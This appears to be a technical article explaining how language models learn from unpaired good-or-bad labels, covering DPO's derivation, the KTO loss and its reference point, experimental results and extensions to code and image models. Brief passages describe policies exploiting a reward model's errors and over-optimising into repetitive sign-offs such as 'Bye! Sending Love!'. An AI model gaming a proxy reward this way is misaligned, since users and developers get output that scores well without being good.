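# Learning from unpaired preference data: alignment without matched comparisons

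## Why DPO needs two responses to the same prompt

Developers of large language models first train a model to predict text, usually fine-tune it on example answers, and then adjust it using judgements of how good its answers are. This last stage is preference optimisation. In its standard form, a person or another model reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, one of the standard methods for learning from these comparisons.

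In unpaired preference data, each record holds one question, one answer and a label of good or bad, like the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that people leave under a chatbot's reply. The good and bad answers may belong to different questions. These records are easier to obtain than paired comparisons, but DPO cannot use them as they stand. Its derivation includes a quantity that is infeasible to compute in practice, and this quantity cancels out only because the two answers share a question.

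### From human judgements to a training objective

A *prompt*, x, is the text a user gives a language model, and a *response*, y, is a complete answer to the prompt. The model assigns each possible response a probability π_θ(y|x), where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts.

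DPO is a shortcut through an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). There the fine-tuned model generates two responses to each prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r(x,y). To connect the number with the marks they need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each of two items has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers the one item is its share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is the exponential of a reward, the share becomes a function of the difference between the rewards. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the other:

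P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Fitting the reward model means making the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising the pair loss, which is the average of −log σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ).

The policy comes next. Developers look for the policy that maximises

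E( r(x,y) ) − β KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

where E is the average over prompts and over the responses that the policy generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The constant β sets how heavily drift counts against reward. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy: Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that without it the policy can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that score well by exploiting the reward model's errors. In RLHF a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), works towards this maximum by generating responses, scoring them and adjusting the policy, over and over. The loop is costly and often unstable, and DPO removes it.

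### How the partition function disappears

Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective and solve it on paper. Fix one prompt and divide the objective by −β. The task is now to minimise the average, over the policy's responses, of

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β

The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the denominator and makes it π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β). If that denominator were a probability distribution, the whole average would be a KL divergence. It is not one, because its values do not sum to one. They sum to

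Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β)

which is the *partition function*. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so we only need to minimise the KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals π_r. The best policy is therefore the reference model with every probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one.

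As a recipe this is of little use. Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly give, and even a rough estimate of it is expensive. But the equation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Any reward is thus a log ratio of two models' probabilities plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Now put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model for two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can report. Replacing π_r with the policy under training gives the DPO loss:

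L_DPO = −E log σ( r_θ(x,y⁺) − r_θ(x,y⁻) ), with r_θ(x,y) = β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The quantity r_θ is the *implicit reward*, which measures how much more or less probable a response is under the policy than under the reference model. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each update raises the log probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻ with the same weight, βσ( r_θ(x,y⁻) − r_θ(x,y⁺) ), which is large when y⁻ has a higher implicit reward than y⁺.

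In the DPO paper's experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the simplification did not reduce performance. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written reference summaries about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO at its best setting.

The β log Z(x) terms cancel because both responses share the prompt x. With different prompts x₁ and x₂, the reward gap would still include β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂), and the reward for a single response would include all of β log Z(x).

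### What a comparison leaves undetermined

Adding a number c(x) to the rewards of all responses to a prompt x leaves every reward difference within that prompt unchanged, even if c(x) varies between prompts. The Bradley–Terry probabilities and the pair loss therefore stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the optimal policy does not change either, since Z(x) absorbs the shift. For a pair-trained reward model, as Zhao puts it, the "zero level is arbitrary for each prompt".

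Suppose a reward model gives the good response to prompt A a reward of 2 and the bad response a reward of 1. For prompt B, the rewards are −1 and −2. The good response's reward is higher by 1 in both cases, so the pair loss is −log σ(1) = 0.313 for each prompt. Now suppose a classifier judges each response separately and counts it as good if its reward r is above zero. Its loss is −log σ(r) on a good response and −log σ(−r) on a bad one.

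| Response | Reward | Classifier's verdict | Classifier's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt A, good | 2 | good, correct | 0.127 |
| Prompt A, bad | 1 | good, wrong | 1.313 |
| Prompt B, good | −1 | bad, wrong | 1.313 |
| Prompt B, bad | −2 | bad, correct | 0.127 |

The classifier gets two of the four verdicts wrong, and its loss is 1.440 per prompt, although the rewards put both pairs in the right order. Subtracting 1.5 from both rewards for A and adding 1.5 to both for B gives each prompt rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. The pair loss is still 0.313, but the classifier now gets all four verdicts right and its loss falls to 0.948 per prompt. Moving the threshold instead of the rewards helps less, because A needs a threshold between 1 and 2 and B needs one between −2 and −1, so any single value leaves at least one mistake.

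The two losses also push the rewards in different directions. For prompt A, the pair loss pulls the good reward up and the bad one down with equal weight, 0.269 each. The classifier's loss pulls the good reward up with a weight of 0.119 and the bad one down with a weight of 0.731, so it mostly lowers the level of the prompt as a whole. Training on single labels is therefore in part training on levels, even if that isn't the aim. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024), whose method scores each response against a shared reference point, proves a version of this. Shifting the rewards by an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the preferences and the optimal policy unchanged, but changes the value that KTO's measure of human utility gives to the responses.

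Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much the undetermined level matters in trained networks when the task is to pick the best responses out of a large mixed pool, which requires comparisons across prompts. They trained small reward models on prompts with four rated responses each, using either a loss that included each prompt's average rating or one that covered only the differences within a prompt. With 1.7 billion parameters, the differences-only model was slightly better at ordering two responses to the same prompt, at 76.1 percent against 75.3. But when each model kept its top-scoring 30 percent of responses to 1,123 new prompts, the differences-only model's selection had an average rating 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference was small, but it was in the same direction in all five matched runs.

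In their other experiment, they took six existing reward models, three of them trained on pairs, and subtracted from each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. If the levels of the pair-trained models were pure noise, this should have helped or at least done no harm. Instead, it lowered the quality of the selection for all six, by 0.148 to 0.333 points for the pair-trained ones. So the pair loss is shift-invariant and does not fix the level, but the levels in a trained model still carry some information. This is presumably because the network scores every prompt with the same parameters, so what it learns about quality on one prompt carries over to others.

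### Separate reward models and implicit rewards

Labels on single responses can train either a separate reward model or a policy directly, through its implicit reward. The missing constant causes a different problem in each case.

A separate reward model can give any score to any response. It can score all responses to an easy prompt high and all responses to a hopeless one low, so an ordinary classifier will do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained at Meta to predict the probability that a user would give a chatbot message a "Love" reaction. The policy learned from this classifier, a safety model and a helpfulness reward model trained on pairs in the usual Bradley–Terry way. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of Love reactions in live tests. Optimising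 a policy against the classifier raised that rate by up to 28 percent, but optimising too strongly produced responses with repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

An implicit reward is more constrained because it is computed from probabilities, which must sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues write this condition as Σ_y π_ref(y|x) e^(r_θ(x,y)/β) = 1, and show that exactly one reward satisfies it among all those that differ only by a constant per prompt. This fixes the zero of an implicit reward at the responses to which the policy and the reference model give the same probability, but that zero doesn't necessarily separate good responses from bad ones.

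In the example, let β be 1, and suppose each of the two prompts has only two possible responses, each with probability one half under the reference model. Z is then 5.05 for prompt A and 0.252 for prompt B. For both prompts, the optimal policy gives the good response a probability of 0.731 and the bad one 0.269, and their implicit rewards are 0.380 and −0.620. The difference in level between the prompts is gone, and a threshold at zero happens to sort all four responses correctly. Now suppose prompt A also has a terrible third response, with a reward of −2, and the reference model produces it 80 percent of the time and the other two 10 percent each. The implicit rewards of the original two become 1.89 and 0.89. Both are above zero because both are better than what the reference model usually writes.

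Because a policy's probabilities for all responses to a prompt sum to one, the implicit reward averaged over the reference model's responses cannot be above zero. Even if users like everything the reference model writes for a prompt, no policy can give all of those responses a positive implicit reward, since raising some probabilities means lowering others. A method that trains a policy on single labels needs a value to compare each response's implicit reward with, and zero is only one option.

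None of this is a problem as long as the implicit reward only ranks responses to the same prompt. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) use it this way to train a model further after DPO. They generate several responses to each prompt with the model, pair the response that has the highest implicit reward with the one that has the lowest, and run DPO again on these pairs. They ignore the constant because it cancels. With a correction for length and some of the original human data mixed in, this raised the models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, by more than 8 percentage points.

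### Three kinds of unpaired data

Each record in *paired data* contains a prompt and two responses, one of them marked as preferred. Each record in *unpaired data* contains a prompt and one response, labeled good or bad. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) uses "unpaired" differently, for responses with no preference label, so its method has to generate the labels.

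Experiments on unpaired learning use data from three sources, and it matters a great deal which.

| Kind of data | Where it comes from | Good and bad response to each prompt? | Mix of prompts behind good and bad labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split pairs | Paired data broken into separate records | Yes | Identical |
| One response per prompt | Paired data with one response of each pair thrown away | No | Alike, if the choice is random |
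| Labels collected singly | Users or raters who judge one response at a time | Only by accident | Can be very different |

Split pairs are the most convenient source of unpaired data, since public preference datasets mostly hold comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues turn n pairs into 2n records by treating every preferred response as good and every dispreferred one as bad. They rightly call this assumption naive, since the better of two poor answers becomes a "good" example and the worse of two excellent ones a "bad" example. Split pairs are also an easy test of learning from unpaired data. The link between the two records is gone, but both are still in the training set, so any constant that belongs to the prompt affects one good record and one bad one. In the example above, the levels of A and B still hurt the classifier, but each level appears in both a good and a bad record.

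Keeping one response per prompt removes that help, because no prompt then has both a good and a bad record. Ethayarajh and colleagues also ran this version, which cut the training data by 72 percent on OpenAssistant, a dataset where some prompts have many responses. The good and bad records still come from the same collection of prompts, so any average difference between the two groups comes from the responses.

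When responses are labelled one at a time, the liked and disliked ones may come from different kinds of prompts. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that writes well and codes badly. Its thumbs-up records will be mostly about writing and its thumbs-down records mostly about code, so a model trained to tell them apart can do well by recognising the topic. This problem is called *prompt mismatch*, and the paper's method, BCO, includes a correction for it. Datasets made by splitting preference pairs, or by randomly choosing one response per prompt, would not reveal the problem, so good results on them are weak evidence that a method will work on real user feedback.

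### What single labels offer and what they lack

A comparison requires generating two responses to the same prompt and having someone read both, whereas a single label can be a by-product of ordinary use. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe such unpaired data as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect, and they designed KTO on the premise that volume could make up for a weaker signal. Whether a developer can collect enough labels depends on how much its product is used. In Han and colleagues' data, only about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages received a Love reaction. At that rate, collecting a hundred thousand Love reactions takes a hundred million messages, which is feasible for Meta and few other companies.

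Labeling each response separately also shows whether both were fine or both were useless, which a comparison leaves open. However, Zhao repeats an old argument for comparisons, that a rater who cannot say whether a response deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1 may still be sure which of two responses is better. This argument is stronger against fine numerical scales than against a simple label of good or bad.

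Unpaired data mainly loses the control that a shared prompt provides. In a pair, the difficulty of the question, the topic, the user's mood and the rater's strictness are usually the same for both responses, so they cancel, just as Z(x) does. A single label mixes these factors with the quality of the response. The Love reactions show how strongly they can affect a label. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often come at the warm end of a conversation. Users seldom reward a refusal, even a proper one, and the classifier learned to score valid refusals low. Its negative label was also weak, because it meant only that nobody had pressed the heart, and most people never press it.

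### Good and bad responses as two distributions

Without pairs, the data can be described as two samples of responses, each from an unknown distribution. For a prompt x, responses labelled good come from the *preferred distribution*, p⁺(y|x), and responses labelled bad come from the *dispreferred distribution*, p⁻(y|x). The two samples can differ in size.

A *density ratio* is the probability of an item under one distribution divided by its probability under another. If a response makes up 6 percent of the good-labelled answers to a prompt and 2 percent of the bad-labelled ones, the ratio p⁺/p⁻ is 3. If good and bad labels are equally common for that prompt, users who see this response will approve of it three times out of four. The implicit reward also uses a density ratio, since it is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy and the reference model.

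A *divergence* is a number that measures how different two distributions are, and it is zero when they are the same. The KL divergence in the RLHF objective is one of many. If two possible responses have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 under one distribution and 0.5 each under another, the KL divergence of the first distribution from the second is 0.75 log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.5) = 0.131. In the other direction it is 0.144, so a divergence, unlike an everyday distance, can depend on the order of the two distributions.

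These quantities suit unpaired data because they can often be estimated from separate averages. For instance, Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, derive a loss that is the sum of one average over the good records and one over the bad records, so no record needs a partner. Their derivation assumes that the prompts in both averages come from the same distribution. This assumption about the whole dataset replaces DPO's requirement that the two responses in each pair share a prompt.

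## KTO: scoring each response against a shared reference point

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a policy directly on single responses labelled good or bad. It compares each response's log ratio with a reference point shared by all the responses in a small batch. Ethayarajh and colleagues published the method in early 2024. They named it after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who developed *prospect theory*, an account of how people judge uncertain gains and losses.

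KTO was motivated partly by a crude baseline that did surprisingly well. Ethayarajh and colleagues simplified PPO to learn from a fixed dataset and replaced the reward model with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every dispreferred one. This matched DPO on every model they tried except the largest, a 30-billion-parameter Llama model, although it was unstable and sensitive to its settings. They reasoned that if rewards this simple are nearly enough, a good-or-bad label may be enough for a loss with the right shape.

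### A value function for responses

Imagine a gamble with an 80 percent chance of winning $100 and a 20 percent chance of losing $100. On average it pays $60, but most people would give it up for much less, as Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, point out. Prospect theory explains this with a *value function*, which measures an outcome z from a reference point z₀, such as the money a person already has:

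v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z ≥ z₀

v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α if z < z₀

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with monetary gambles, the median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25. Each further dollar adds less value than the one before because α is below one, and a loss counts for more than an equal gain because λ is above one. With these numbers, winning $100 has a value of 57.5 and losing $100 a value of −129.5, so the gamble is worth 0.8 × 57.5 − 0.2 × 129.5 = 20.1. A certain gain of about $30 has the same value.

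To apply this to language models, Ethayarajh and colleagues treat a response as the outcome and measure it by its log ratio,

ρ(x,y) = log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

which is the implicit reward without the factor β. The original value function makes training numerically unstable because of its exponent: with α below one, the curve is infinitely steep at the reference point. They use the logistic function σ instead, which also flattens out in both directions. In place of λ they use two weights, λ_D for good ("desirable") responses and λ_U for bad ("undesirable") ones. The value of a response is then

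v(x,y) = λ_D σ( β(ρ(x,y) − z₀) ) if y is good

v(x,y) = λ_U σ( β(z₀ − ρ(x,y)) ) if y is bad

and the loss is

L_KTO = E( λ_y − v(x,y) )

where λ_y is the weight that goes with the response's label. The constant β sets how quickly the curve flattens.

Suppose a response has a log ratio ρ of 3, z₀ is 1, β is 0.1 and both weights are 1. Then β(ρ − z₀) is 0.2, and σ(0.2) is 0.550. The loss is 1 − 0.550 = 0.450 if the response is labeled good and 1 − σ(−0.2) = 0.550 if it is labeled bad. Because the log ratio is above the reference point, the loss is below one half for a good label and above one half for a bad one.

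Each update moves the log probability of a response up if it is good and down if it is bad, with a weight of

λ_y β σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), where t = β(ρ − z₀)

In the example, the weight is 0.0248 for either label. It would be 0.0049, a fifth as much, at a log ratio of 30 or −28, which are equally far from z₀. Under KTO, a good response that the policy has made very improbable therefore has almost no influence. DPO's weight, by contrast, keeps growing as the policy ranks a pair more wrongly.

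KTO follows prospect theory only loosely. In the original value function, λ multiplies outcomes below the reference point. KTO's weights depend on the label instead, so a good response keeps the weight λ_D even while its log ratio is below z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify this by saying they expect good responses to be above z₀ and bad ones below it by the end of training. Both weights default to 1, which removes loss aversion.

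### Estimating the reference point

Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a response against everything else the model might have written. The natural reference point for a prompt is therefore the average log ratio of the policy's responses to that prompt, which is KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

The KL divergence is a better threshold than zero. For prompt A in the earlier example, with the terrible third response added, the optimal policy gave the two original responses implicit rewards of 1.89 and 0.89. Both are above zero, but the KL divergence for that prompt, 1.26, falls between them.

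Computing the KL divergence would mean generating responses during training, which is the slow step that DPO avoids. KTO uses a cheap substitute. Within each small batch of m records, it matches each prompt with the response from the next record, which gives (x₁,y₂), (x₂,y₃) and so on up to (x_m,y₁). Each response now follows a prompt it has nothing to do with. The estimate is the average of their log ratios, or zero if that average is negative:

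ẑ₀ = max( 0, (1/m) Σ ρ(x_i, y_j) ), where y_j is the response from the next record

If four mismatched pairs have log ratios of 2, −1, 0.5 and 2.5, the average is 1 and z₀ is 1, as in the example above. If the log ratios are −2, −1, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is −0.5 and z₀ is set to 0.

Using the matched responses would take less compute, since training already computes their log ratios, while the mismatched ones require an extra pass through the model. But the matched responses are often in the dataset because they are clearly good or clearly bad, so their log ratios can be unusually large in either direction.

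KTO clamps its estimate at zero because a KL divergence is never negative, whereas an average over text that the policy didn't write can be. The clamp reduces the estimate's variance but biases it upwards. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept this bias and argue that a person's reference point would also be biased, since people give too much weight to whatever they have rated recently. Their argument supports tolerating some bias, but it doesn't show that the two biases are alike.

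KTO also holds z₀ constant in each update, with no gradient passing through it, which makes training more stable. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by shifting z₀, which would require changing the probability of answers to unrelated questions. With z₀ fixed, the label alone determines whether a response becomes more or less probable, and z₀ affects only the size of the step.

The KTO paper argues that the method works because a policy that bluntly raises the probability of good responses also raises the KL term, z₀, and the loss does not improve. The policy therefore has to learn what makes a response good. But no gradient passes through z₀, so this pressure can only act with a delay, through the value of z₀ in later batches.

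A shared reference point also does not remove the differences in reward level between prompts. Prompt B in the earlier example had implicit rewards of 0.38 and −0.62, and its own KL divergence is 0.11, which again falls between them. If the two prompts are in the same batch and share the average of their divergences, 0.68, then the worse of A's two original responses, at 0.89, is above the reference point, and B's good response, at 0.38, is below it. The updates still go in the right direction, but their sizes depend partly on which prompts are in the batch.

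Estimating z₀ is sometimes unnecessary. If developers have already fine-tuned the reference model on the same good responses, the estimate quickly approaches zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest fixing it at zero to save computation. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) uses split pairs to compare KTO with a similar loss that always sets the KL term to zero. One loss clearly did better on each dataset, but neither did better on all of them, and KTO sometimes took 60 percent longer to train.

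### Weighting unequal numbers of good and bad labels

User feedback rarely contains equal numbers of good and bad responses. For n_D good responses weighted by λ_D and n_U bad responses weighted by λ_U, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) between 1 and 1.5. If there are ten bad responses for every good one and λ_U is 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. At 10 the two groups have equal total weight, and at 15 the good responses have 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones.

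The range comes from experiments rather than a derivation. A ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on a mixture of three datasets, and equal weights worked best on UltraFeedback, a large set of prompts with AI-rated responses. The authors suggest that a ratio below 1 may be better for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more than producing excellent ones.

The choice of λ_D can matter as much as the choice of method. In one set of runs with equal numbers of good and bad responses, raising λ_D from 1 to 2 reduced the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, from 53.5 to 43.0. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 reduced the score on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 30.5. KTO also needs a learning rate two to ten times as high as DPO's, because its log ratios tend to be smaller.

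### The original experiments

The 2024 experiments used only data from paired datasets. Most runs used split pairs, some kept only one response per prompt, and one series discarded a growing share of the good responses. None used labels that people had given to single responses, so the experiments did not test KTO on the kind of feedback it was designed for.

The largest comparison covered four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained them on a mixture of three public preference datasets, splitting the pairs into separate examples for KTO. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with the preferred answers in the dataset. When supervised fine-tuning came first, KTO was about as good as DPO at every size. Without that step, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30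 billion parameters. KTO and DPO did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

The Llama result is partly because DPO performs badly without fine-tuning first. Without it, the models' responses became much longer, and they rambled and invented whole conversations. KTO kept responses at roughly their original length, and the Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well with KTO alone as with fine-tuning followed by KTO.

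To check whether KTO was benefiting from the pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded random portions of the good responses before training Llama-7B. When they discarded 90 percent, most bad responses were no longer paired with a good one. They set λ_D to 13.33 to compensate, and KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full data. This shows that KTO does not need both responses to each prompt. But the test is modest, because in the same paper DPO and the other methods tested before KTO added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. It also did not test mismatched prompts, since the remaining good responses answered a random sample of the same prompts as the bad ones.

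The most striking results are for Zephyr, a model based on Mistral-7B, after one pass through UltraFeedback. The table covers GSM8K, BBH, TydiQA (question answering in several languages), and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO, split pairs | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
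| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, split pairs, z₀ fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, split pairs, log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |

KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K, and still led by 10 points with half as much data and only one response per prompt. With split pairs, it trailed DPO by 5.3 points on TydiQA. On tests of general knowledge and programming, the methods in the table were within about 1.5 points of each other.

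The last two rows help explain KTO's advantage over DPO. Removing the reference point lowered KTO's score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH, but KTO still scored well above DPO on both. Replacing σ with log σ, the curve that DPO uses, lowered KTO's scores on the same two tests by 11.0 and 9.4 points, and brought KTO to within three points of DPO on all four tests. In these runs, most of KTO's advantage depended on a curve that flattens in both directions. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not try such a curve in a loss for pairs, so these results are weak evidence about whether single labels are better or worse than paired comparisons.

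The smaller differences may also be noise. All the GSM8K scores in these runs are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions. A score near 50 percent would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points, nearly as large as the effect of removing z₀.

A third experiment trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, whose responses do not depend on one another. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO model's responses beat the dataset's answers 60.0 percent of the time. KTO's did so 65.2 percent of the time when it was trained on all the responses and 63.1 percent when it was trained on one per prompt. The 90 percent confidence intervals extend about 3.7 points on each side and overlap, so these results do not establish that KTO was better. The gap was larger with human judges, who made 214 comparisons for each model. They preferred KTO's responses to the dataset's answers 72.9 percent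 of the time and DPO's 62.1 percent, a difference significant at the 5 percent level.

These results made KTO the standard example of learning without pairs, but they come from models that are now old, and later comparisons have been less favourable. Jung and colleagues, for instance, found that KTO raised the win rate only about half as much as DPO did on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

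### Explanations for KTO's results

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer two theoretical reasons why KTO might match DPO even without a larger volume of data.

Comparisons do not show how satisfied people are. Suppose a good response has a reward of 2 and a bad one has a reward of 1, with z₀ at 1.5 and β at 1. Their values on the logistic curve are 0.62 and 0.38. If both rewards rise by 3, the values become 0.97 and 0.92, which would describe a user who is happy with either response. The Bradley–Terry probability is the same in both cases.

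According to the newest version of the paper, the theorem behind this argument requires z₀ to stay fixed while the rewards shift. This is a strong condition, because if z₀ is the average reward of the policy's responses, it rises by 3 along with the rewards and the values do not change. The theorem therefore shows that comparisons lack some information about human satisfaction, but not that KTO recovers it.

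The other explanation concerns contradictory preferences. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer response y_a to y_b and 40 percent prefer y_b. The policy that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

π_θ(y_a|x) / π_θ(y_b|x) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) · π_ref(y_a|x) / π_ref(y_b|x)

where p is the majority's share. With p at 0.6 and β at 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds of y_a against y_b by 58. If the reference model favours y_b by 100 to 1, the trained policy still produces y_b more often, by about 63 to 37, although most raters prefer y_a.

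KTO's loss has no such stopping point. When the pairs are split, y_a has more good labels than bad ones, and y_b has more bad ones than good. So with equal weights, every KTO update raises the likelihood of y_a relative to y_b. An earlier version of the theorem made the stronger claim that the optimal KTO policy produces only y_a.

The practical difference is smaller than this suggests. DPO also moves the policy towards the majority's choice, and ends up favouring the minority's only if the reference model strongly favours it or the raters are almost evenly split. If 51 percent of raters prefer one response, DPO raises its odds over the other by a factor of only 1.5. KTO's updates shrink as the log ratios move away from z₀, so a real training run may stop short as well. Siding with the majority is also not always desirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that it conflicts with many theories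 of fairness, and that widespread use could make models' behaviour more uniform.

Because the curve flattens, an example's influence on training approaches zero as its log ratio becomes very high or very low. This helps when a response labelled good has a very low log ratio because someone mislabelled it. But the label may also be correct and the response hard to learn, in which case KTO underfits. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest reducing β and training for longer. They recommend KTO for data that is binary to begin with, especially if one label is much more common than the other. For paired data with little noise and few contradictions, they expect DPO to do better because KTO tends to underfit.

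*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) suggests a related explanation for KTO's poor results in its experiments. Early updates can make good responses that appear later in the data much less probable. By the time training reaches them, their log ratios are so far below z₀ that they barely affect the policy. With z₀ at 1 and β at 0.1, a good response with a log ratio of −49 gets less than 3 percent of the maximum weight, whereas a loss based on log σ would give it nearly full weight. Switching to log σ made KTO worse in the Zephyr runs, however, so the best loss probably depends on whether the responses with very low log ratios are mostly mislabelled or mostly hard.

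Later researchers have also interpreted KTO without any appeal to psychology, as a way of estimating a divergence between good and bad responses.

### Extensions to new data, code and images

KTO uses prospect theory's value function but omits its weighting function, which describes how people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Ethayarajh and colleagues left it out because users never see the full range of responses a model could give. Liu and colleagues, who include two of KTO's creators, later added it to KTO, DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement-learning method similar to PPO).

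Liu and colleagues changed KTO in two ways. Their version regularly replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, and it limits the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word) to between 0.22 and 4.48. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on responses that a reward model had scored and sorted into pairs. Standard KTO did significantly worse with a fixed dataset than with new responses that the policy generated during training. With both changes, the fixed dataset gave results as good as the new responses did. Most of the gain came from updating the reference model, so the experiment supports frequent updates more strongly than it supports the theory of human perception.

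KTO can also use labels for parts of a response. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides programs into functions and runs automatic tests on each one. Ordinary KTO would reduce the probability of a whole program because of one faulty function. The paper's loss adds a second KTO term, with its own reference point, that treats each function separately as good or bad. The labels come from running the code, so they don't depend on comparisons as those in the original KTO experiments did.

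For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, this improved on ordinary KTO by 11.5 percent on BigCodeBench Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks. The gain is relative and from a low base, since the model solved only 5.4 percent of the tasks before training. Replacing the tests with another language model's judgements made the results worse, because that model marked too many correct functions as faulty.

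*Diffusion-KTO*, introduced in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024), applies KTO to *diffusion models*, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Calculating the probability of a finished image would require adding up the probabilities of all the sequences of steps that could lead to it, which is infeasible. Diffusion-KTO therefore applies the loss to one randomly chosen step at a time, using the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that step. It estimates the reference point from unrelated examples in the batch and clamps it at zero, as KTO does.

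Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people had chosen between two images for the same prompt. They counted an image as good if it had won at least one comparison and as bad otherwise, which gave 237,530 good images and 690,538 bad ones. During training, they drew good images 80 percent of the time. The logistic curve, which flattens for both gains and losses, worked better than curves that flatten for only one of them.

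Human judges preferred the resulting images to those of the original model 75 percent of the time, and to those of Diffusion-DPO, the paired method, 69 percent of the time. The study collected only 300 responses in total. It also compared against the published Diffusion-DPO model instead of retraining one under the same conditions, so the difference may not come from the loss. On two of the five automatic measures, the advantage over Diffusion-DPO was small, with win rates of 53.2 and 51.6 percent.

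*ELBO-KTO* adapts the method to diffusion language models, which fill in missing words in parallel rather than writing from left to right. The exact probability of a response is again infeasible to compute. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the log probability with the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO), which never exceeds it. The method estimates the ELBO by hiding random parts of the response and measuring how well the model predicts them. The log ratio becomes the difference between the policy's ELBO and the reference model's.

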